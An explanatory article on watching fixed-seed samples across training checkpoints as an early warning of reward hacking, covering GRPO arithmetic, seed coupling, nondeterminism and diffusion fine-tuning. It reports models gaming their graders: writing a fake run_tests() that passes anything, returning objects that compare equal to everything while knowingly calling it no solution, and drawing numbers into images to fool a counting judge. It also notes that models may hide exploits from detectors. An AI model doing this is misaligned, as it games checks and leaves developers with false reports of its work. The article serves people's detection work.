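# Tracking fixed-seed samples across checkpoints as an early warning of reward exploitation

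## Reward exploitation and the case for watching the same samples

Tracking fixed-seed samples is a way to monitor a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, during training. Developers save copies of the model at regular intervals, give every copy the same prompts and random numbers, and compare the outputs. People who train image generators have done this for years to see whether a model is improving. The same comparison might also give early warning of reward exploitation, in which a model learns to score well in training in ways its developers did not want. The method is attractive because the copies are saved anyway, and generating a few dozen outputs from each takes little compute compared with training.

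### Fine-tuning against a reward

A generative model first learns from a large body of text or images to produce similar material. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training that adapts it to a purpose. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model generates an output for a prompt, a program or a second model scores the output, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The model is not shown a right answer. The score is called the reward, and a rollout is one such output, or one whole episode if the model acts in several steps.

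A computer must be able to calculate the reward many thousands of times in a run, and what developers want can seldom be calculated that way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use click-through rates or watch time instead. The score that training maximises is the proxy reward. The true reward, which some papers call the "gold" or "clean" reward, is the intended objective. Developers measure it, if at all, with a stricter or more resource-intensive evaluation.

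Pan and colleagues use road traffic to classify the ways a proxy can go wrong. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to limit emissions, little hard acceleration. A proxy for these aims can seem reasonable and still be flawed. It may include both aims but give acceleration too little weight. It may replace commute time with average speed, which is similar but not equivalent. Or it may measure speed only on highways, so that congestion moves to local streets, which the proxy doesn't cover.

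Reward exploitation, usually called reward hacking in the literature, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective, or that harm it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) score computer programs from 0 to 1 on two sets of tests, an incomplete set that supplies the training reward and a complete set. A program counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. They call a program that scores 0.8 on the incomplete tests and 0.5 on the complete ones narrow but honest. The line between poor work and exploitation therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

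### A program that grades itself

Code suits this kind of training because tests can score it automatically. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the known tricks: changing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied a simple version. They gave two small language models programming problems from LeetCode, a collection of practice exercises. The prompt tells the model that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, but does not show that function. Nothing stops the model from writing a `run_tests()` of its own, and if it does, the grader runs it. The reward is

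reward = 0.5 (if the code compiles) + 3 (if it passes the real tests *or* the model's own `run_tests()`)

A correct solution earns a reward of 3.5, and so does `return 0` with a `run_tests()` that passes anything. An honest attempt with a bug earns 0.5.

Wong, Engels and Nanda, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, built a coding environment with the same kind of loophole and a medical conversation environment that partly rewards sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement for its own sake. Image models exploit rewards too. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded an image generator for drawing a requested number of animals, as judged by a second model, and the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture.

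### Training on groups of rollouts

How does a trick that turns up once become a habit? Deng and colleagues, like Beigi and colleagues, train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model generates several rollouts, by default 16 in Deng and colleagues' runs, and the algorithm compares each rollout only with the others from the same prompt. Deng and colleagues approximate the resulting signal as

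signal = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

with a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. A positive signal makes the rollout more probable in future and a negative one makes it less so.

The table applies the formula to a hard problem on which every honest attempt fails. Each group has 16 attempts, and the number of exploits varies between groups. An exploit scores 3.5 and a failure scores 0.5.

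| Group of 16 rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Signal for each exploit | Signal for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 failures | 0.50 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 exploit, 15 failures | 0.69 | 0.73 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 exploits, 8 failures | 2.00 | 1.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 exploits, 1 failure | 3.31 | 0.73 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 exploits | 3.50 | 0 | 0 | none present |

While no rollout contains the exploit, the model learns nothing from the problem. The first exploit to appear by chance gets the strongest reinforcement that any single exploit will get. Once all 16 rollouts exploit the reward, the signal is zero, so comparing them does not discourage the exploit. An honest solution in the group does not by itself prevent the exploit from being reinforced. If one rollout solves the problem and another fakes the tests, both get +2.65 because their rewards are equal.

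Many developers look for loopholes before training starts. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that its developers kept auditing rollouts throughout training because the model, as it changed, might find shortcuts that the earlier screening missed. They also set the reward of every confirmed exploit to zero, and the share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2%. Audits of this sort cover whatever the model produced on that day's training prompts, whereas a fixed panel follows the same prompts and seeds across checkpoints.

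### Checkpoints and seeds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. Its usual purpose is to let a run resume after an interruption, and Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, a guide to a training script in the company's open-source Diffusers library, recommends checkpoints for this reason. Each checkpoint is also a working model, so anyone who has the file can generate outputs from it.

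Generation involves chance. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. The random numbers come from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so the same weights, prompt and seed should in principle give the same output.

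A fixed panel is a set of inputs chosen before training and given to every checkpoint. A fixed-seed sample is an output generated from a panel input with the same random numbers at every checkpoint. Deng and colleagues' default is 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 256 rollouts. Generating a panel of 64 outputs of similar length every ten steps would add 64 outputs to the 2,560 training rollouts from those steps, an increase of 2.5%.

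### Where the practice comes from

Watching the same samples during training goes back at least to the image generators of the 2010s. *DCGAN Tutorial* (Inkawhich, 2018), an introduction for users of the software library PyTorch, trains a generative adversarial network on photographs of celebrities. In such a network, a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Before training begins, the code draws 64 lists of 100 random numbers and stores them as `fixed_noise`. During training, it feeds the same 64 lists to the generator at intervals so that the user can watch faces take shape. These checks are useful because, as Inkawhich warns, wrong settings make this sort of training collapse "with little explanation of what went wrong".

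The custom continued with diffusion models. The script in Hugging Face's *Train a diffusion model* resets the same seed at every evaluation, generates 16 images and saves them as a four-by-four grid, once every ten passes through the training data. It uses a separate random number generator for the grid because an earlier version reset the generator that also shuffled the training data, so evaluation affected training. According to the note on the correction in the diffusers code, the model then saw the same sequence of examples after every evaluation and overfitted.

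In fine-tuning tools, the fixed input became a prompt. Hugging Face's *Textual Inversion* offers users a validation prompt for tracking training progress in images. In Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to a method that trains only a small number of added weights, one example command sets the validation prompt ("A naruto with blue eyes."), the seed (1337) and a checkpoint every 500 steps. The run lasts 15,000 steps, so it produces thirty checkpoints. A Hugging Face page on evaluation uses fixed prompts with finished models, running the same prompts through two released versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

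These tools are used with models that learn from example images rather than from a reward, and the user wants to know whether the pictures are getting better. Black and colleagues used the same format in reinforcement learning, with each row of pictures following one prompt and one seed over the course of training. For each training method, they also picked by hand the last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate. They were therefore already judging when training had gone too far, but only to decide which results to show.

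The format works for text as well. Beigi and colleagues print such a row for a sorting task, with the same data at every checkpoint. At step 20 the model sorts the list with Python's built-in sorting function. At step 40 it returns an object that compares equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests succeeds, and the accompanying reasoning presents this as a proper solution. The answer at step 80 is the same, but the reasoning includes doubt. By step 140 the reasoning includes the words "This is not solving the problem", but the model still submits the object.

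### The argument in five premises

For a developer watching that row during the run, step 40 would have been the time to intervene. The case for using fixed-seed samples as an early warning is that developers can watch them in every run with little effort. This case depends on five premises, all of which must be true.

1. *Fixing the inputs and seeds makes changes between checkpoints attributable to training.* Ordinary training rollouts come from new prompts at every step, so a change in them may be due to the prompts. Beigi and colleagues put a fixed set of questions to every checkpoint for this reason: a change in the answers then reflects a change in the model. Fixed-seed sampling goes further and holds the random numbers still as well, on the assumption that this removes chance as an explanation for whatever differs.

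2. *The exploit shows in the panel's outputs.* For that, the panel has to give the model an occasion to use it. A panel of essay questions will not prompt anyone to write a fake `run_tests()`. The exploit must also be recognisable to whoever, or whatever, reads the outputs. A fake test function is there in the text for a programmer to find, whereas flattery in a medical conversation is a matter of degree.

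3. *It shows well before it dominates.* The exploit rate is the share of a model's outputs at one training step that exploit the reward. Onset is the first step at which that rate passes a stated threshold, which Deng and colleagues set at one half. Lead time is the number of steps between a warning and onset. It has to be long enough for at least one checkpoint to fall within it and for somebody to respond. Deng and colleagues describe the worrying case, in which training discovers a rare exploit and amplifies it rapidly.

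4. *Developers can tell the exploit from harmless change at a tolerable rate of false alarms.* The whole purpose of training is to change the outputs, so change alone proves nothing. Nearly all of Black and colleagues' pictures drifted towards a cartoon style when the reward was for matching the prompt, and they could only guess whether this came from the model's original training data or from a judge that finds cartoons easier to read. Pan and colleagues pose the general problem as a detection task: notice when the true reward starts to drop, and seldom raise the alarm over a benign model.

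5. *Acting on the alarm does not ruin it.* A developer who gets a warning can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, repair the reward, or penalise the behaviour from then on. The penalty is the delicate choice. If the detector's verdict becomes part of the reward, training favours any exploit that the detector misses, and Deng and colleagues warn that models may learn to obfuscate what they are doing. A slower version of the same thing could in principle happen with no penalty at all, if developers keep adjusting and restarting a run until the panel looks clean.

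## What a fixed prompt and seed hold constant

According to premise 1, a developer who fixes the panel's prompts and seeds can attribute any change between checkpoints to training. How far this holds depends on how the model uses its random numbers, which differs between image generators and language models. It also depends on the computer, because the same weights, prompt and seed do not always give the same output.

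### How a seed determines an image

The noise from which a diffusion model starts is a grid of random numbers. At each of tens or hundreds of steps, the network computes a direction in which to change the grid, given the prompt and the grid's current state. The sampler, which is the procedure that carries out the steps, then applies the change:

next grid = current grid + step size × direction + noise level × new random numbers

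The seed fixes the starting grid. A deterministic sampler, which has a noise level of zero, adds no randomness after that, so the same weights and prompt turn that grid into the same picture every time. A stochastic sampler has a noise level above zero and adds new random numbers at every step, which also affect the picture.

In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) measured how much the starting grid and the noise added during sampling affect the final picture. They generated faces in 250 steps and scored the similarity of pairs of pictures, with 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs that shared the noise added during the steps averaged 0.91, even though many came from different networks, while pairs that did not share it averaged 0.02. The starting grid made little difference. With the same added noise,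 pairs scored 0.93 from the same grid and 0.89 from different grids. With a sampler like this one, a developer who saved only the starting grid would see a new face at every checkpoint even if training had changed nothing.

A seed also reproduces the added noise, but only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order each time. If the whole panel shares one random number generator, adding a picture or changing the number of steps shifts every later draw. Giving each panel item its own seed is safer.

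*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually fine-tune image models on stochastic samples, which are more varied, and then use a deterministic sampler with the finished model. In one of the paper's runs, the average reward rose from 0.32 before fine-tuning to 1.03 with stochastic sampling, but only to 0.92 with deterministic sampling. A deterministic panel is easier to reproduce, but its images differ slightly from the ones rewarded in training, so an exploit could look weaker on the panel than in the rollouts.

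When every random draw is fixed, a picture can stay much the same despite large changes to the network. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models that differed in architecture and training method but were trained on the same small photographs. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 starting grids, used deterministic samplers, and counted how often a copy-detection network rated the two pictures as close matches. Even the least similar pair of models matched about 70% of the time. Separately trained generative adversarial networks, an older type of model, did not show this agreement. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that several released checkpoints of Stable Diffusion also produced much more similar pictures when the whole noise sequence was fixed than when the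 seeds were independent.

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by proposing that all the models have learned the same underlying distribution of images, from which the training photographs are only a sample. Fine-tuning against a reward deliberately moves a model away from that distribution, so their result does not guarantee that a panel's pictures will stay recognisable throughout a run. However, neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their pictures should match at least as closely as those from the models in the study. A written number that appears in a picture of a dog is easy to notice when the dog's pose and the background are unchanged from the previous checkpoint.

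### Drawing text with shared random numbers

A language model needs random numbers to draw each token. One way to make the draw is the Gumbel-max trick:

chosen token = the token with the largest value of ln(probability) + noise

The program draws a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary, using the formula −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. This noise has a Gumbel distribution, so adding it to each token's log-probability and picking the highest total selects each token with exactly its own probability. Coupling two models means giving them the same noise values. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues developed this into a method of comparing language models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025). They note that PyTorch's default sampler already works this way, so running two models with the same seed is enough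 to couple them.

Suppose a model has just written a solution to one of Deng and colleagues' programming problems. It can end the answer, write `#` to begin a comment, or write `def` to begin another function, which might be a fake `run_tests()`. Between steps 100 and 110, training raises the probability of `def` from 5% to 20%. The table shows the result with two seeds.

| | End | `#` | `def` | Chosen token |
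|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at step 100 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Probability at step 110 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Noise from seed A | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Total at step 100 | 0.84 | −0.89 | −2.90 | End |
| Total at step 110 | 0.69 | −1.11 | −1.51 | End |
| Noise from seed B | 0.30 | −0.40 | 2.10 | |
| Total at step 100 | −0.06 | −1.79 | −0.90 | End |
| Total at step 110 | −0.21 | −2.01 | 0.49 | `def` |

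Over many seeds, these two checkpoints would choose the same token 84% of the time with shared Gumbel noise, but only 48% of the time with separate random numbers. No method could exceed 85%, because 15 percentage points of probability have moved from the other tokens to `def`. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) reports that shared Gumbel noise often comes close to the maximum possible agreement on real next-token probabilities too.

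Coupling also rules out misleading changes. With shared Gumbel noise, the choice can only move to a token that has become more likely relative to the one it replaces. So no seed can switch from `def` at step 100 to End at step 110. With fresh random numbers, 3% of sample pairs would make that switch, even though `def` has become four times as likely.

This close match lasts only until the first token that differs. After that, the two checkpoints are continuing different texts, so their next-token probabilities differ for that reason alone, and the shared noise acts on unrelated choices. Nothing in the procedure brings the texts back together. If two checkpoints agree on 99% of tokens while their texts are still the same, 37% of their texts will be identical after 100 tokens, 5% after 300, and practically none after 1,000. Stochastic image sampling behaves differently. When Emmerling and colleagues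 started from two unrelated grids but added the same noise, the similarity between the grids rose to nearly 1 within the first tenth of the steps.

With a fixed seed, two checkpoints' long answers share an opening and then become separate attempts, so the developer can't compare them line by line as versions of one text. The attempts may still have something in common, such as whether they cheat, and that is enough to make coupling somewhat useful for counting exploits.

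### When coupling saves samples

Let X be 1 if an output from the earlier checkpoint exploits the reward and 0 if it does not. Let Y be the same for the later checkpoint's output on the same panel item. The average of Y − X over the panel estimates how much the exploit rate has risen. The variance of the difference determines how precise this estimate is:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

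The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the same panel items tend to produce exploits at both checkpoints. The larger it is, the fewer samples the developer needs.

Suppose half of a large pool of prompts are hard and the model exploits the reward only on those. If the exploit rate on the hard prompts rises from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 20%. The table gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, for 64 pairs of outputs.

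| What the two checkpoints share | Overall exploit rate | Covariance | Variance of the difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% → 20% | 0 | 0.25 | 6.3 points |
| Prompts | 10% → 20% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 5.7 points |
| Prompts and random numbers, at best | 10% → 20% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 3.8 points |
| Any of these | 0% → 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 5.0 points |

The third row assumes perfect coupling, where every item that produced an exploit at the earlier checkpoint does so again at the later one. The developer then needs 57% fewer samples than with shared prompts alone. If the texts diverge early and end up unrelated, the developer needs as many samples as in the second row.

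The last row matters most for an early warning. Before an exploit first appears, X is always 0, so it has no covariance with anything and coupling does not improve the estimate. Fixed seeds can be a disadvantage at this stage, because 64 draws that miss a rare exploit at one checkpoint will mostly miss it again at the next.

On multiple-choice computer science questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples with coupling to estimate the difference in accuracy between two small Llama models with an error of about 3.4 percentage points. The saving reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones. They expect coupling to help most with fine-tuned or compressed versions of one model, and neighbouring checkpoints fit that description well. However, each answer in these tests was a single letter, so the texts could not diverge partway through. Tests on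 mathematics and programming gave qualitatively similar results, but there are many more places for long reasoning texts to diverge.

Using the same seeds should also help less as training goes on if a developer compares each checkpoint with the starting model to see how far it has drifted, because the two models become less similar. Consecutive checkpoints are more alike, so the benefit should shrink less when each checkpoint is compared with the one before.

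Coupling can also change the result when a person or a second model picks the better of two outputs. Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives the better of two possible answers 50% of the time and the later one 60%. With separate random numbers, the later checkpoint wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with shared random numbers it wins 10% and loses none. The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases, but sharing the numbers removes the losses due to luck. In their experiments with several models, coupling changed the ranking, so developers should not mix win rates from coupled and uncoupled samples on one chart.

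### Why the same weights can give different outputs

A seed controls only the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculations behind the probabilities can also vary, and that holding them constant requires separate steps.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article of September 2025, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The article identifies batching as the main cause of variation between runs. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which programs called kernels add numbers on the GPU, the processor that runs the model. An output can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Many people had blamed the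 unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel calculations can finish, but the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results when repeated a thousand times.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with random sampling turned off so that the model always took the most probable token. The model still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

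Such splits happen where two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one set-up assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another set-up assigned them 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead. The researchers ran the same weights on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, again without random sampling. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format. On a small set of competition problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On a panel, a difference of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

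Images vary too. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six image generators, making each picture once alone and once in a batch, with the same prompt and seed. They used a standard measure of structural similarity on which identical pictures score 1. The size of the effect depended on the model and number format:

- HiDream-O1, a diffusion model, gave identical pictures in a 16-bit format. In an 8-bit format the average similarity fell to 0.69.
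- FLUX 3 Klein, another diffusion model, scored 0.999 in a 16-bit format. In a separate test, though, moving from one type of GPU to another brought the similarity down to 0.70.
- Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro, which build pictures token by token as a language model builds text, scored about 0.6 and 0.4 in a 16-bit format.

The researchers suggest that one changed token affects all the later ones in a token-by-token model, while a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step and can absorb small errors. Most of the altered pictures were as good as the originals. Pictures containing digits were an exception. In one, the batched version showed wrong numbers on a scoreboard. Such errors matter for a panel meant to catch exploits like the one Black and colleagues found, where the generator wrote numbers into its pictures.

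When Conde and colleagues repeated a run exactly, with the same batch and GPU, every picture came out the same as before. A developer can therefore remove much of the problem by keeping the hardware, software and batch size the same throughout training. Conde and colleagues recommend generating one picture at a time, which is slower but removes the effect of batching.

The same precaution does not always work for text. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a test in which three identical runs of a single prompt gave three different texts under the software's default kernels, with no random sampling and no other requests in the batch. *Vosti* (2026) notes that serving software can add further variation by splitting a long prompt into parts or reusing stored calculations from an earlier request. Training can also change a text panel's batches, because an answer that becomes shorter finishes sooner and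 leaves fewer requests running alongside the others.

Generation can be made repeatable, but this slows it somewhat. With Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *CoRun* (2026) fixes the shape of each calculation, and generated repeatable text 15% to 324% faster than kernels that give the same results at any batch size. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4%. Some developers may also want repeatable generation for training. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning runs, small numerical differences between the generating and training software led to a collapse in reward, and making the two match exactly prevented it.

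Whichever fix they use, developers can check it by running the panel twice on the starting checkpoint. If 5% of the outputs differ, about that much change between later checkpoints may have nothing to do with training. Even if the two runs match exactly, developers may learn almost nothing about where the model is heading from one output that changes later. Training caused the change, but a tiny update to the weights can tip a choice between "know" and "have" just as a rounding error can.

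### Three ways to build a panel

Instead of fixing the seed, a developer can keep the prompts and draw fresh samples at every checkpoint, or generate nothing and measure how each checkpoint responds to existing texts.

In its simplest form, this last design uses the probability that each checkpoint gives to a finished text, such as a solution with a fake `run_tests()`. The program feeds in the text, reads the probability of each token given the ones before it, and adds up the logarithms, with no random draw. Corvelo Benz and colleagues similarly note that, for questions with two possible answers, reading the two probabilities gives the exact difference between models without sampling.

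Measuring the probability of a fixed answer at each checkpoint makes it possible to follow an exploit that is still too rare to sample. Suppose the probability of a particular cheating answer rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A panel of 64 samples would probably contain no example at either checkpoint, but the natural logarithm of the probability would rise by 2.3. Rounding still affects the measurement. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the probability of "know" moved by three percentage points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines how token probabilities vary between runs, including cases where the text stays the same. But because the text is fixed, such an error cannot change the words that follow.

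This method works only if somebody has already written the exploit down. The probability of one version is also a poor guide to the total probability of cheating, since a model can write a fake test function in many ways. Developers can instead prompt each checkpoint to evaluate a finished solution, though this tests how the model evaluates cheating rather than whether it cheats.

| Design | What can vary besides the weights | Suited to | Main weakness |
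|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts and fixed seeds | Rounding, batching and hardware | Images, short answers and the openings of long texts | Repeats the same draws, and long texts part early |
| Fixed prompts with fresh samples | The same, plus the luck of the draw | Estimating the exploit rate in long texts | Needs more samples when outputs would otherwise stay closely matched |
| Fixed finished texts | Small errors in the probabilities | Following a known exploit while it is still rare | Covers only the texts chosen in advance |

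Fixed seeds suit pictures because a person can see at a glance what has changed. For long texts, little is lost by using fresh samples, because shared random numbers stop helping once the texts diverge. Fresh samples also make exact reproducibility less important. Yuan and colleagues recommend several random samples with error bars wherever there is enough computing power, and reserve the 32-bit format for evaluations that rely on a single run without random sampling. A developer worried about a particular trick, such as the fake `run_tests()`, can add a few written examples of it to either kind of panel and track their probabilities with very little extra computation.

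## What fixed-seed images reveal during diffusion fine-tuning

According to premise 2, an exploit must be visible in the panel's outputs. This is easiest to test on image generators, because fixed seeds suit pictures better than long texts. Exploits are visible in many published sequences, but some exploits look like improvements, and a panel with only one seed per prompt misses others.

### Noise and misspelt turtles

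In 2023, Black and colleagues used file size after JPEG compression as one of their rewards. All their pictures measured 512 by 512 pixels, so only the content could change the file size. When they rewarded small files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained. When they rewarded large files, it added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG compresses badly. Eventually the pictures contained nothing recognisable.

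The counting exploit is subtler. The judge was LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, and the reward measured how closely its description matched the prompt. In one picture, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles, and LLaVA mistook the written number for the number of animals. Anyone looking at a panel would notice the lettering, which no prompt had asked for, but might well miss the two extra turtles without counting.

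Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such results, so they picked the last good checkpoint by hand. They gave no rule for deciding when a model had begun to deteriorate. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this method does not scale because somebody has to inspect the pictures. That is a fair objection for a company with hundreds of runs, but less so for one expensive run, where a person might look at a few dozen pictures per checkpoint.

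A small panel can also represent many other prompts. Black and colleagues trained a model for aesthetic quality on the names of 45 common animals, then measured the reward on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects. The effect carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. A panel can therefore include prompts from outside the training set, but those too different from it may make a change look weaker than it is.

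### Repeating the whole noise sequence

In *Implicit Diffusion*, Marion, Korba and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm for fine-tuning diffusion models and illustrate it with fixed examples at successive training steps. They rewarded brightness or darkness in handwritten digits and redness in colour photographs. For a set of bedroom pictures, they generated the same examples every five steps.

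They held all the noise fixed, including the random numbers their sampler adds during generation. This let them follow "a given realization of the stochastic denoising process" as the weights changed.

They also generated these pictures separately from the training pictures. Their algorithm updates the weights while training pictures are still partly denoised, so several successive versions of the model contribute to each one. They generated the illustrations from start to finish with the current weights, so each comes from a single checkpoint, as premise 1 requires.

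The reward here directly measures how red a picture is, so there is no judge to fool, but the model can lose everything else in the picture as it raises the reward. At first it kept the subject. It made a digit brighter by thickening the strokes, and it left the background black. But the published examples come from the runs that emphasized reward most strongly, and in those the images could stop resembling the original data after enough steps. Marion and colleagues also saw some mode collapse, in which a model loses variety and produces only a few kinds of picture. They selected the examples for illustration, so a developer cannot use the sequences to estimate how often a panel would catch such a failure.

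### High rewards and worsening pictures

A panel is worth having only if it shows something that the reward curve, which every developer already watches, does not. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) provides a clear example. The researchers trained a 5-step version of Stable Diffusion to imitate a 50-step version. Both models received the same prompt and starting noise, and the reward was the similarity of their finished pictures. The researchers measured this with encoders, networks that summarise a picture as a list of numbers.

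The runs lasted 20 epochs of 16 pictures each. Most of the gain in reward came in the first ten epochs, and for every encoder-based reward the peak fell between epochs 12 and 17. After that the reward stayed high or kept rising, but the pictures stopped improving. The researchers continued one run to epoch 50 and followed a single prompt and seed. The picture remained stable for a few epochs beyond the usual stopping point, then deteriorated, and by epoch 35 it had structured artefacts that the reward did not penalise.

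The mathematics of encoders explains how this can happen. Suppose an encoder turns a picture with *D* values into a list of *d* numbers. For small changes to the picture,

number of independent changes that leave the reward the same ≥ *D* − *d*

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If the encoder outputs 1,000 numbers, there are at least 785,432 independent ways to alter the picture slightly without affecting the reward. People would not notice most of these changes either. But once the model has matched everything the encoder can detect, the reward does not stop it from drifting in the remaining directions, some of which lead to visible artefacts.

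Tighkhorshid and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot use the reward to decide when to stop training. Instead, they set the length of training by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. They also warn that exploitation starts earlier and is harder to detect at larger scales and resolutions, so their run may be a comparatively easy case.

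Two models can earn the same reward and produce visibly different images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with several methods until the images scored about 7 from a model that predicts aesthetic ratings, then compared images made with the same seed. Images from two existing methods, one of them Black and colleagues', had become uniform in style, background and sunlight, while those from Zhang and colleagues' own method were more varied and realistic.

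In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured such losses. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for two tasks, writing legible text in a picture and following prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. They scored the results with metrics that were not used as the reward. HPSv3 predicts human preferences, CLIPScore estimates how well a picture matches its prompt, and diversity is the average difference between pictures in a group, as measured by an encoder.

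| Model | Proxy reward | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.58 for text, 0.63 for objects | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| Text task, ordinary training | 0.93 | 8.11 | 27.9 | 18.15 |
| Text task, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 28.7 | 21.60 |
| Objects task, ordinary training | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.60 |
| Objects task, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 24.95 |

Ordinary training on the objects task raised the reward by half and cut diversity by 29%. The images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples along object edges. He and colleagues' method, GARDO, reached practically the same rewards with much less damage, so the reward curves alone would hardly have distinguished the two runs. GARDO penalises departures from an earlier version of the model, but only for the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look least trustworthy, and it gives extra weight to good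 images that differ from the rest of their group.

### One seed or several

An artefact, such as ripples around a dog's ears, can show in a single picture, so one seed is enough to raise a suspicion but not to confirm it. Tighkhorshid and colleagues say of their own sequences that one prompt and seed cannot distinguish a systematic effect from "a favorable example". Before stopping a run, a developer should check whether the artefact also appears with other seeds and prompts.

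Loss of variety is different because it can only be seen by comparing images of the same prompt, so the panel needs several seeds per prompt. Suppose the panel has one seed for the prompt "a wolf", and during training its image changes from a plain photograph to a painting of a wolf at sunset. This could look like progress. With eight seeds, the developer might see eight paintings of a wolf in front of much the same sunset.

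He and colleagues' diversity measure works on such a group:

diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − similarity of the two pictures' encodings)

One picture gives no pairs to compare, four give six, and eight give 28. Some prompts allow less variety than others, so the score is best compared with the starting model's score for the same prompts and seeds. A high score is not always good, because a model could raise its diversity by producing strange or poor pictures. To prevent this, He et al. give the bonus for being different only to pictures with above-average rewards.

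A related symptom is that the model repeats a style across prompts, which a developer can notice with one seed per prompt. Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison, using seed 42 for every picture. However, if all prompts share a seed, the shared noise may itself make some layouts similar. A developer can see how much of that similarity existed before training by generating pictures from the starting model with the same seed. Tighkhorshid and colleagues avoid the problem in one experiment by giving each prompt its own seed.

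General measures of quality can miss a loss of variety. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained one version of a model twice, changing only the training seed. The two runs had similar, fairly poor FID scores of about 29 and 30. But recall, a measure of variety, was 0.54 in one run and 0.39 in the other. Coverage, the share of real photographs with a close match among the generated ones, was 0.81 and 0.44. A developer therefore can't assume that a run has kept its variety because an earlier one with the same settings did.

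Images can also lose what the prompt asked for. The aesthetic predictor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments scores images without using the prompt, so it does not penalize missing objects. After training on this score, the researchers tried prompts such as "Four wolves in the park" and "A green colored rabbit". Models trained with existing methods followed these prompts less faithfully than the model trained with the new method.

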